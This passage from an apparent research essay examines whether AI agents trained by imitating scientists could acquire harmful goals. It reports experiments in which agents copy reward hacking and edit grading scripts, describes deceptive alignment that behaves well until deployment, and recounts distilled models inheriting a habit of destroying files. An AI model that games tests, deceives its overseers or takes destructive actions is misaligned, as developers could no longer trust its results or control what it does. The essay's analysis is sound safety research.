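Training a model on examples of bad conduct in one kind of task can change its behaviour in others. In experiments discussed by Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests. The model then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world, although its training examples mentioned neither. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who secretly puts security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training made the Assistant more like that kind of character. When the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not show this broader change, because obeying a request doesn't suggest malice.

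A model trained to imitate scientists could generalise from questionable research in the same way. The risk is probably smaller, because misconduct would make up a tiny share of the data, whereas those experiments used training sets full of bad code. Developers could also mark doubtful decisions so that the model learns them as examples of what a careless researcher does, but this would work only for the cases they recognise.

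A model can pick up bad conduct without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents from six leading models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Agents had instructions not to write code specifically to pass the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

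When agents based on gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, which a program had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The weights never changed, so the agents were copying from their context.

Part of the effect arose because cheating seemed to be allowed. When single agents read that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. The example also showed agents a method that worked, which may be why rejecting cheats only partly prevented more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them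 cheated too.

The habit also carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, where the shared file was empty. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on this problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the difference disappeared. This suggests that replacing the agent from time to time during a long research project could limit the spread of bad habits, though the new agent would lack some of the project's history.

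These results suggest that the earlier estimate of 280 cases of misconduct a year is too low. It assumes that copies cheat as often as separate researchers do, but if the copies all read the same project files, others could imitate one successful falsification. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the same networks, so the spread depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so they represent only a narrow part of research.

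Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain the variation between models. None of the models in the experiments had learned only by imitation, so it is unknown whether a model trained only to imitate careful scientists would resist a colleague's bad example as well as Claude did.

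## Goals that could arise in the predictor itself

A simulated scientist may have the real scientist's goals, but the network that produces the simulation could also have goals that no scientist had. It might imitate people accurately throughout training because doing so served those goals, and stop once imitation no longer served them.

### Optimising in order to imitate

An optimiser is a process that searches for whatever best achieves some goal. Christiano distinguishes two ways an imitator could contain one. The optimiser can be downstream of the imitation, as when a model that imitates a chess player looks for good moves because the player would. It can also be upstream, where some process in the network has a goal and predicts the player's moves as a means to it.

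Developers can learn about downstream goals, which the model inherits from the scientists it imitates, by studying those scientists. Wanting more computing time is one example. They would learn nothing this way about an upstream goal, which arises in the predictor itself. They would learn little more from a long record of good imitation, because a predictor pursuing such a goal could produce the same record.

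When Christiano drew this distinction, he thought language models mostly had the downstream kind. It was much easier to get a model to solve a problem by having it imitate someone working through it than by writing a text whose next word only a solver could predict. He expected real systems to be a mixture, and did not think argument alone could show when the balance would shift. Each stronger model that still worked by imitating human steps would be weak evidence that the shift comes later.

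One participant in the discussion argued that the predictor would eventually develop goals of its own. An exact description of a human brain is very long because the brain is so complicated. A general reasoner that knows about evolution and culture could infer many facts about people from their circumstances, so its description might be shorter. Training that favours short descriptions would then favour a reasoner that imitates people as a means to some other goal. Another participant replied that such a reasoner must also run efficiently, since it has to fit inside the network, and that few learning methods are both efficient and powerful.

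### Why predicting a person can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky argues that language models are predictors rather than imitators, and that this affects how capable they can become. For example, a web page might list the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The person who wrote "8,633, 89, 97" needed one multiplication, but a model that sees only 8,633 has to factor it to predict the rest. That takes 24 divisions if it tries the primes in order, and the difference in work grows enormously with larger primes.

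Predicting a person's mistakes is harder than making them, because the predictor has to know the person well enough to tell which mistake is coming. An author may also spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict one token at a time. And the model has to predict a paper's results section, which reports outcomes that the researchers themselves may not have been able to predict.

Human ability therefore sets no ceiling on how well a model could do at this task, but training won't necessarily take a model far past it. One critic imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player first sees the opponent's move in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player who wins a third of the time has learned nothing about how to break it. Another critic pointed out that a network has limited capacity. Running the same faulty reasoning is often the most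 efficient way to predict a systematic error, and random errors are rarely worth predicting at all. In many places, then, a network might still think like the person it is predicting.

Pretraining on papers rewards a model for predicting experimental results, so it could learn to forecast some of them better than the scientists could. But the cloning loss counts only the researcher's actions, so a clone that could tell in advance that an experiment would fail should still run it if the researcher would have. Developers might draw out this knowledge by asking for a forecast directly, and could compare the answer with the model's conclusion when it imitates a person reasoning step by step. If the imitation does better, much of the model's useful ability comes from copying human steps.

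None of this gives the predictor a goal. A weather model can forecast storms better than any person without aiming to cause or prevent them. Yudkowsky's point means we can't assume that a system trained on human behaviour will be no more capable than people, but a separate argument is needed to show that it would have goals. Cohen and Hutter restate and answer several such arguments. Krueger's and Branwen's arguments concern what the model learns about the people or characters it imitates, while the other four concern the prediction process itself.

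### The attention director

The oldest of the four comes from a 2008 post by Yudkowsky. In the version given by Cohen and Hutter, it runs as follows:

1. To imitate people, a system predicts what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and which thoughts to pursue.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, namely an accurate prediction.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to gain complete control over humanity first, if possible, and use all available resources.
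5. The part of the system that directs attention will recognise this and do it.

Cohen and Hutter note that the fourth premise is most plausible for long-term goals, whereas a prediction is due almost at once. Their main reply concerns what the attention director could learn about its own effects. To choose between ways of directing attention, it needs a model of their effects. In one possible model, its choices affect only the computation that produces the current prediction. In another, they also affect the computer as a physical object, and through it the rest of the world.

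The confined model fits everything that happens in training. The director chooses what to attend to, the network finishes its calculation, and a prediction comes out. The director's choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation before it ended, and later effects don't matter for getting that prediction right. The wider model fits equally well, but it needs an extra part describing how choices inside the network change events outside it. A learner that prefers simpler explanations will therefore use the confined model. The director then has no reason to seize anything, because in its model its choices affect nothing outside the computation.

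Cohen and Hutter argue that the wider model would require something extra even if the predictor already knew a great deal about Earth, including that it contains computers running AI. A complete description of Earth would include only the choice the director actually makes, but to compare options, the director also needs to know what would follow from the choices it doesn't make. It would have to find the right computer in its description of Earth and replace that computer's state with the one each option would produce. The laws of physics don't specify where to make the replacement, so the link between the options and that computer is always an addition to the model.

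Suppose the link takes 20 bits to describe, and the learner halves a model's weight for every extra bit. The confined model then has 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight of the wider model, and ordinary training never changes this ratio. But if a choice once affected the outside world in a way that showed up in the network's input, and the wider model made this observation a million times more likely than the confined model did, the two would have about equal weight.

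The reply therefore depends on the computation having no side effects that the director could notice, but real hardware can have them. Cohen and Hutter accept that some computations might affect the outside world through side channels, which are physical effects not covered by the machine's specification. They argue that this is unlikely to happen first by accident, because engineers build computers to prevent it in normal operation. They also argue that a director using the confined model has no reason to look for a way to cause it.

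The part about simplicity is less certain. Nobody knows how to measure the complexity the link would add to a trained network, and 20 bits is only an illustration. A model trained on thousands of papers about AI already represents processors, training runs and side channels in detail, so the link could add little complexity. Gradient descent also favours simple explanations only roughly.

The reply is strongest when developers train on finished traces, because the model's predictions then don't influence what it sees next. With DAgger, the imitator works on projects and experts say what they would have done, so its earlier choices determine which situations it is trained on later. DAgger doesn't reward the imitator for making those situations easier to predict. But the imitator's outputs now affect its training data, so the confined model, in which outputs don't change the world, no longer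 explains all of that data.

### A planner that someone else has to aim

Yudkowsky argued more briefly in 2023 that an imitator that can simulate people reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter add the step needed to make this a threat, which is that the part of the network with that ability will probably discover that controlling humanity is the best way to achieve its ends, and will take control.

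Part of their reply is again that people don't plan by seizing control of everything. They also find a more basic mistake, which is to assume that a plan would carry itself out. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions, and a model of what those actions do. If it plans how to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account, its output is a list of keystrokes in the computer's memory, and nothing happens unless something else types them. The plan would carry itself out only if the available actions were changes to that same memory. There would be no reason to give those actions to a routine that exists to simulate people, because people don't plan by editing a network's memory.

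This reply works well for an imitator that only writes text. A research agent with tools carries out the plans it simulates, but those plans come from the scientist it is imitating, so the danger is that it inherits the scientist's goal. The planner itself would be the problem only if it ran with a goal that none of the imitated people had.

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues show how a pure predictor can contain such a planner without using it. They trained networks from scratch on recordings of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order while avoiding walls. The agents moved on a grid in one environment and controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot in the other. The recordings contained no rewards or labels for the agents' goals. The networks learned only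 to predict the next action and, as a side task, the next observation.

In the grid world, a simple classifier could predict which location an agent was heading for from the network's internal activity, and its confidence grew as the agent moved. The researchers then trained a small controller for each location to alter the activity halfway through the network. By switching the controllers on in sequence, they made the network complete longer routes that visited the locations in new orders, with a high success rate. Without the controllers, it completed these routes about once in a million attempts.

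The network had therefore learned how to pursue goals, but on the new tasks it did so only when something outside it supplied them. That fits the reply's description of a routine that runs only when given inputs, but it also shows that a small addition was enough to supply the goals. The environments were simple and the goals were places to walk to, so a network that predicts scientists might organise its planning quite differently.

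### Imitating until training ends

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a system behaves well during training in order to keep its goals, then pursues them once training is over. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019. It could arise in a network trained to imitate people if a routine inside the network had its own goal and learned that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs in training determine how its parameters change, and that its outputs after training affect the world. The routine would then have the network imitate people accurately until the developers deployed it. Such a network would fit the training data as well as one that only imitates people.

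According to Cohen and Hutter, the original paper took its examples from reinforcement learning and argued only that this could happen, so applying the argument to imitation takes an extra step. They give two reasons to doubt that step. The first is that the routine doesn't need those three beliefs. Training shapes it only through its effect on the accuracy of the current prediction, so the environment relevant to its task can end with the next parameter update. It also doesn't need a belief about which part of the world it is, since a planner can choose well just by knowing what each option leads to.

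The second reason is that training should gradually remove the deceptive routine. Some part of the network has to work out what a person would do. During training, the deceptive routine only approves that answer every time, which a much simpler function could do equally well, so its parameters would be more useful for something else, such as spotting exceptions. If the two parts share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect the deceptive function to decay, just as a network trained on both pictures and sound would lose its ability to recognise music if it were then trained only on pictures. They admit that this argument depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

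Cloning trains the routine to give the human imitation most of the weight, but then almost stops changing it. Suppose the network mixes two predictions, the imitation, which gives the recorded action a probability of 0.6, and an alternative, which gives it 0.01. The routine computes a score that sets the imitation's weight. When the weight is 0.5, cloning pushes the score up by 0.48, in the same units as the earlier table of pushes. The push falls to 0.01 at a weight of 0.99 and to 0.001 at 0.999. If the routine would respond differently to some sign that training is over, and that sign never appears in the traces, the cloning loss does nothing to correct this.

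Removing the routine therefore requires another pressure, such as a preference for simpler networks or competition for its parameters. Both are plausible, but their strength is unknown. The first reply seems better. A research imitator may know a lot about how developers train and deploy AI, especially if it copies safety researchers, but pure imitation doesn't reward it for connecting that knowledge to a goal that outlasts the current prediction.

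### Malign hypotheses

Christiano's 2016 argument starts from an idealised predictor that weighs every explanation it can compute by how simple it is and how well it fits the data. Some of these explanations describe whole universes with intelligent inhabitants. The inhabitants might realise that a predictor could be simulating them. They could then broadcast data resembling what such a predictor is trying to explain, so that it gives more weight to the explanation that describes their universe. Later they could insert a well-timed error, chosen to make people in the predictor's world build an AI that serves the inhabitants. Christiano thinks it is possible but unlikely that this argument holds for the systems people will actually build.

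Cohen and Hutter focus on the luck the inhabitants would need to produce exactly the data that the predictor has seen. In Christiano's version, the inhabitants improve their chances by sampling only important worlds that a bad prediction could exploit. But the predictor could then leave out the inhabitants and adopt the shorter explanation that its data came from an important and exploitable world. Including the inhabitants doesn't help the predictor specify where in that world the data came from, because they would have to pick that location too. If the explanation with the inhabitants were simpler, people should also believe it about everything they have ever observed.

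The argument depends on whether "important and exploitable worlds" have a shorter description than a universe whose inhabitants work out which worlds those are. A few simple laws of physics might produce the inhabitants, while the set of worlds could be very hard to define directly. Cohen and Hutter think the direct description is shorter, but they don't calculate either length.

Existing neural networks are far from this scenario, because none could simulate a civilisation to predict a researcher's next step. It is easier to imagine part of a network predicting well for a long time and then giving a harmful answer. Cohen and colleagues' imitator, which asks for help, would limit the damage in either case as long as the true model stays among its leading models. If the harmful model is much simpler than a true model of a person, the imitator would have to consider many more models to keep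 the true one among them, and would ask for help more often.

### Planning inside language models

The arguments about upstream goals would be easier to judge if researchers knew how much planning models learn from prediction training alone. Most of the direct evidence comes from small language tasks. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) look for an internal representation of a future word that causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an".

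Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest consistently chose "an" where it was needed. It had internal features for the upcoming word "accountant" that raised the probability of "an", and switching such features off made the right article less likely. The researchers also tested the models on rhyming couplets, using 985 opening lines. Even the larger models rarely prepared a line for its final word. The researchers could often steer the models to a different rhyme, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

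Larger models don't necessarily plan more. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets in three model families, at more than ten sizes up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the internal activity at the line break contained information about the coming rhyme. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63% of 100 attempts, based on five pairs of prompts. It had almost no effect in the largest Qwen and Llama models, because those models drew on the rhyming word in the first line when producing the rhyme.

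Most of the models that Hanna and Ameisen examined had received further training after pretraining, so these results don't isolate the effect of training on prediction. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on programming tasks, starting from the first 60 that the tuned version solved. The base model also planned for later parts of the code, but less effectively, so the tuning seems to have refined an ability the model already had.

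Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models plan so little because, in pretraining, a model always receives the real previous word, even when it would have chosen badly, so poor planning does little harm to its predictions. They expect more pressure to plan when a model has to continue from its own output, as in reinforcement learning. Cloning on research traces is like pretraining in this respect, because the model always sees the researcher's real history.

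All of this planning is about upcoming text. None of these experiments tested whether a predictor has a goal of its own, and no published study appears to have tested this in a large model trained only by prediction. Kobayashi and colleagues' networks come closest, since they learned from prediction alone, but they are far smaller and simpler than a research assistant. Researchers could test this directly by training a large model on human records with no rewards at any stage, showing it signs that training has ended, and looking for behaviour that none of its demonstrators would show. A negative result would be evidence only about the signs they tried.

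### Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Developers could also choose a form of training that makes upstream goals less likely. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor whose training never depends on the effects of its predictions. The developers fix the dataset in advance, don't feed the results of deployment back into the same training run, and don't choose between saved versions based on how well they performed in use.

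Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that is not a copy of a person, because they worry that ordinary pretraining passes on human drives such as self-preservation. They would rewrite each claim "X" in the training data as "this author wrote X" and have the model estimate separately whether X is true. Any planning would happen in a separate program that people can inspect. The predictor would also estimate the harm from each answer so that the system could withhold dangerous ones.

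Their safety argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when predictors are grouped by training loss before any training takes place. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion. Nobody has measured either number for a real system.

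*R* is expected to be tiny because many separate errors would have to line up by chance. With an inner optimiser they wouldn't need to, because one routine can coordinate thousands of errors through the weights they share. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises. They expect a hidden optimiser either to show up in the predictor's explanations or to raise its loss, but they don't claim to have ruled one out. They suggest a test that compares predictors with the same loss and checks whether anything that guides training, such as gradient size, predicts which ones have a harmless stand-in for dangerous behaviour. If it does, *C* could be large.

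The proof doesn't cover interactions between predictors, which matters for a laboratory that plans to run a thousand copies. Behaviour cloning on a fixed set of finished traces meets the proof's main condition on training, but training several clones and keeping the one that does the best research breaks it.

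## What happens when selection for results is added

Developers can select for results without rewarding any model by keeping the clone that does the best research. More commonly, they collect many attempts at a task, discard the failures, and train a model to imitate the rest. This is usually called supervised fine-tuning.

### How filtering changes a policy

Filtered imitation uses the ordinary cloning loss. The selection happens earlier, when the developer decides which traces to keep. If a model attempts a task many times and only the successes survive, a perfect clone of the survivors follows the policy

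$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,P(\text{success}\mid\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau')\,P(\text{success}\mid\tau')}$$

where τ is a whole attempt and P(success | τ) is its chance of passing the filter. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. An approach's new share is therefore proportional to its old share times its chance of passing.

Imitating only successful attempts is close to reinforcement learning. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), supervised fine-tuning with the failures removed fits the model to the old distribution weighted by reward, and well-known self-training methods such as STaR and ReST follow this pattern. If successes get a reward of 1 and failures get 0, failed attempts also contribute nothing to the policy gradient given earlier, so both methods move the weights in the same direction on the first training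 step. They diverge afterwards because reinforcement learning keeps generating new attempts, while filtered imitation trains on a fixed batch.

Suppose a research agent takes a shortcut, such as editing the script that grades its experiment, in 5% of its attempts. Attempts that use the shortcut pass the check 90% of the time, and honest attempts pass 10% of the time. Of 1,000 attempts, 45 of the 50 that use the shortcut pass, as do 95 of the 950 honest ones. The shortcut therefore appears in 45 of the 140 passing attempts, or 32%. The table shows what happens if the developer trains the agent on the passing attempts, collects new attempts and repeats the process.

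| Rounds of filtering | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 32% | 36% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 81% | 75% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 97% | 88% | 0.3% |

A developer who looks only at the pass rate sees it rise from 14% to 88% and misses that honest success has almost disappeared. Cloning all 1,000 attempts would have left the shortcut at 5%.

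Each round of selection multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 9, the ratio of the two pass rates. A reviewer who catches half the shortcuts only slows the growth, and the shortcut's share still reaches 83% after three rounds. To stop the growth, the reviewer would have to catch eight in nine. Easier tasks are much safer, because if honest work passed 80% of the time, three rounds would raise the shortcut's share only from 5% to 7%. Research has few easy tasks, so it is closer to the case where the shortcut spreads quickly.

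Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed something similar in reinforcement learning on coding tasks where models could rewrite the code that tested them. The models went back to honest solutions for a while. When honest solutions still earned little reward, the models returned to hacking the tests, this time using different strategies that succeeded.

Filtering human traces is less risky because it happens only once, since the people who produced them don't retrain on the surviving records. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II that learned this way. Its developers trained it to imitate a large collection of human games, then fine-tuned it on top-tier games, which worked better than using either set alone. The ResearchTrails dataset is also filtered this way, though not deliberately, because every project in it led to a NeurIPS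 paper. If cutting corners makes a paper more likely, it is more common in those projects than in research generally.

### Filters in current research systems

Most developers of research agents train them on filtered output from models rather than from people. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of such agents, explains that collecting expert traces by hand is slow and costly. Developers therefore train agents to imitate correct traces from stronger models or repeatedly fine-tune a model on its own output, often as preparation for reinforcement learning.

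In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer difficult questions by searching the web and delegating parts of the work to copies of itself. They kept a main agent's trace only if its final answer was correct, and a helper's trace only if the main agent it worked for had answered correctly. They also removed traces with repeated identical searches, invented citations or misused tools. They trained with next-token prediction on the model's reasoning and tool calls, without using a reward.

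The trained model scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, up from 43.4 for the starting model. Part of that gain comes from delegation, because the starting model had no comparable way to manage long tasks. The filter also lets through lucky answers along with well-supported ones. This matters little for web questions, but in research a false positive can look exactly like a success.

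Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryRSI*, select by judgment because their agents propose hypotheses, mostly in the life sciences, that have no answer key. Other agents compare the proposals without knowing who wrote them, and a rating system turns the comparisons into scores. The system then gives credit to the agents whose recorded work contributed to each proposal, and trains a model with 27 billion parameters on the credited actions:

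$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i} w_i\,\bar{\ell}_i(\theta), \qquad \bar{\ell}_i(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t \in C_i} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of trace *i*, based mainly on its credit, and the second formula is the average cloning loss over the set *C*ᵢ of *n*ᵢ credited tokens in that trace. Training thus uses the cloning loss, weighted by how well the work turned out. The filter kept 2,397 of 15,792 traces, and the model was trained to predict only 2.12% of the tokens in those.

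After two rounds, the average quality score from an AI judge rose from 4.86 to 5.39. Falsifiability rose from 4.00 to 6.20, but importance fell from 6.48 to 6.04 and novelty from 4.87 to 4.58. The agents got better at specifying tests, but their ideas became slightly less interesting. Human reviewers rated 41% of the model's revisions as improvements and 12% as worse, compared with 31% and 32% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

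The agents also became more persistent. They abandoned their current line of work for a new one in 21.7% of episodes before training and 5.0% after two rounds. This may be because the credit depended partly on progress over earlier versions of a hypothesis, but Zhong and colleagues also revised the agents' workflow between rounds. Staying with an idea is often good research practice and is very different from resisting an operator. Still, the change shows that selecting traces can affect one of the four parts of agency without anyone setting that as a goal.

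Filters can also favour effort. For *O-Researcher* (2026), a team at the phone maker OPPO generated three attempts at each question and discarded any with fewer than ten reasoning steps or five tool uses. An AI judge chose among the rest, and people checked a sample. The team then trained the model further, with rewards for report quality, tool use and formatting.

### Copying a model that learned from rewards

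A developer could avoid both filters and rewards by training a model to imitate one that someone else trained with rewards. The imitator may then acquire what the other model learned from those rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned version solved more problems at every number of attempts tested. The fine-tuning was pure imitation, but at least some of the skill the small model copied came from R1's rewards.

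Unwanted behaviors can pass from model to model too, even when the training data is carefully filtered. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model to delete files and accounts whenever it could. They had it carry out 400 harmless tasks, such as listing directories, and discarded every trace that matched any of 25 patterns for words like "delete", "wipe" or "purge". Then they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining traces.

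When the new model faced ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, its first real action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. In a simulation that carried out the model's commands, 33.9% of episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original. The first model learned its habit from supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't directly show that a habit learned from rewards would transfer, but there is no obvious reason why the habit's origin would matter.

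Visible bad examples can affect a model even when they are rare. In *Countdown-Code*, models can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the answer. A model trained on another model's traces learned to tamper when about 1% of those traces contained tampering.

Removing every bad result may not be enough either. Azarbal and colleagues report in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* that training on perfectly labelled outcomes can still make a model more likely to hack its tests. They generated solutions under one prompt and trained the model to produce them under another. Half of the reasoning traces in the training data mentioned a test case, and 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests. Filtering by outcome leaves such reasoning in the data for the model to copy.

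These results also matter for a project that starts with human records, because a model would probably have to rewrite the records before training. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites work in which a model's attitudes passed to models from other families through ordinary training data, even after the entire dataset was paraphrased. If the rewriting model learned from rewards, the imitator may have learned less purely from humans than its developers think.

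### Rewards with a penalty for leaving the imitator

A common compromise is to train a good imitator first, then use reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from it:

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta} R(\tau) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

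Here π₀ is the imitator and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is a measure of how much the new policy differs from the imitator. It is large if the new policy often does things the imitator would rarely do. Gong and colleagues used this kind of penalty when they rewarded a cloned model for resembling researchers.

The policy that maximises this objective is

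$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the imitator with every attempt reweighted by its reward, much as in filtered imitation. In the shortcut example, the expected rewards are 0.9 and 0.1. The best policy uses the shortcut in 10% of attempts if β is 1, and in 99% if β is 0.1. Filtered imitation has no β, and according to *Agent Q* (2024), only the number of training rounds limits how far the model drifts. After *n* rounds of perfect cloning, the policy is proportional to π₀ times the chance of success to the power *n*, so adding a round has a similar effect to weakening the penalty.

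The penalty protects less than it appears to. If the imitator takes the shortcut one time in 20, a policy that always takes it has a divergence of log 20, or about 3 nats, from the imitator. A limit of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something the imitator does once in 22,000 attempts, and a limit of 20 nats allows something the imitator does once in 485 million.

A developer also wants the new policy to stay close to the human researchers, but can measure only its KL divergence from the imitator. Suppose no researcher in the data would ever edit the grading script, but an imperfect imitator would edit it in one out of every thousand projects. A policy that edits the script in every project can be only 6.9 nats from the imitator, even though its divergence from the researchers is infinite.

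Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem persists for a predictor that weights all computable explanations of its data by their simplicity. For any explanation of how researchers behave, there is a slightly longer one in which they behave the same way until some event that has never happened, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Both explanations fit the data equally well until the event occurs, so the longer one keeps a fixed fraction of the shorter one's weight, however much human data the predictor is given.

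If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the longer explanation has about a millionth of the weight. A reward-seeking policy that adopts it after the event adds about 14 nats of divergence, but only once. Over a project of 200 decisions, that averages 0.07 nats per decision, which could easily go unnoticed. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the total divergence over a system's lifetime, not the divergence per token. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, so the safe limit grows extremely slowly as data is added.

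One experiment tested a simpler version of the problem with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student in a conversation, and the system under training played the teacher. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward based on how positive another model judged the reply to be. Over the whole conversation of 256 tokens, the teacher had to stay within 10 or 20 nats of ordinary Mixtral.

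The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then often replied with nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the teacher used most of them early in the conversation and needed few more to stay silent from then on. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, it did this less reliably. An AI judge preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 10-nat version's in 85% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat version's in 89%.

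It is hard to believe that one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a hesitant student with silence, so the trained policy was probably much further from people than from Mixtral. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The proof requires a policy that is simple because it maximises reward. Silence is simple and was probably close to the best policy available, but it wasn't simple for that reason. The harm was also trivial. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can stop behaving like a person while staying within a limit that sounds strict.

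They propose measuring divergence from the imitator that asks for help when unsure. As long as that imitator's guarantee holds, a policy within 10 nats of it is also within 10 nats of the researcher, and can't do anything the researcher would never do. Nobody knows how to build a practical version, and some developers now leave out the divergence penalty altogether. Yue and colleagues followed this practice when they compared training algorithms. When they added a very weak penalty, the model did about as well on its first attempt but solved far fewer problems within 128 attempts.

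### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If rewards mostly bring out abilities a model already has from pretraining, developers might not need much outcome-based training. Yue and colleagues argue that rewards currently work this way. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

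The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. In another run, training raised first-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but reduced the share solved within 256 attempts. The original models also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models produce solutions they could already reach more often, and lose some rarer ones.

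Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a lower total can hide new abilities. A model with a one in eight chance of solving a problem is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't improve the model's score on this measure, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries. In their main run, three quarters of the training raised first-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while accuracy within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

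They also found that during training the model became able to solve some problems it had originally failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts on difficult tests than the original model did. But standard training has little to reinforce on such problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems requiring new reasoning are the ones that provide no successful example. The same limit applied in the earlier worked example, where reinforcement learning could find the second dataset only because the model already tried it sometimes.

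Research agents search, read and act on what they find, so tests in which models use tools are more relevant. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 200 search questions. One imitated correct search traces constructed from the dataset's annotations, and the other received a reward for each correct answer. The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each kind each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

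| Type of question | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |
| Total | 243 | 247 | 251 |

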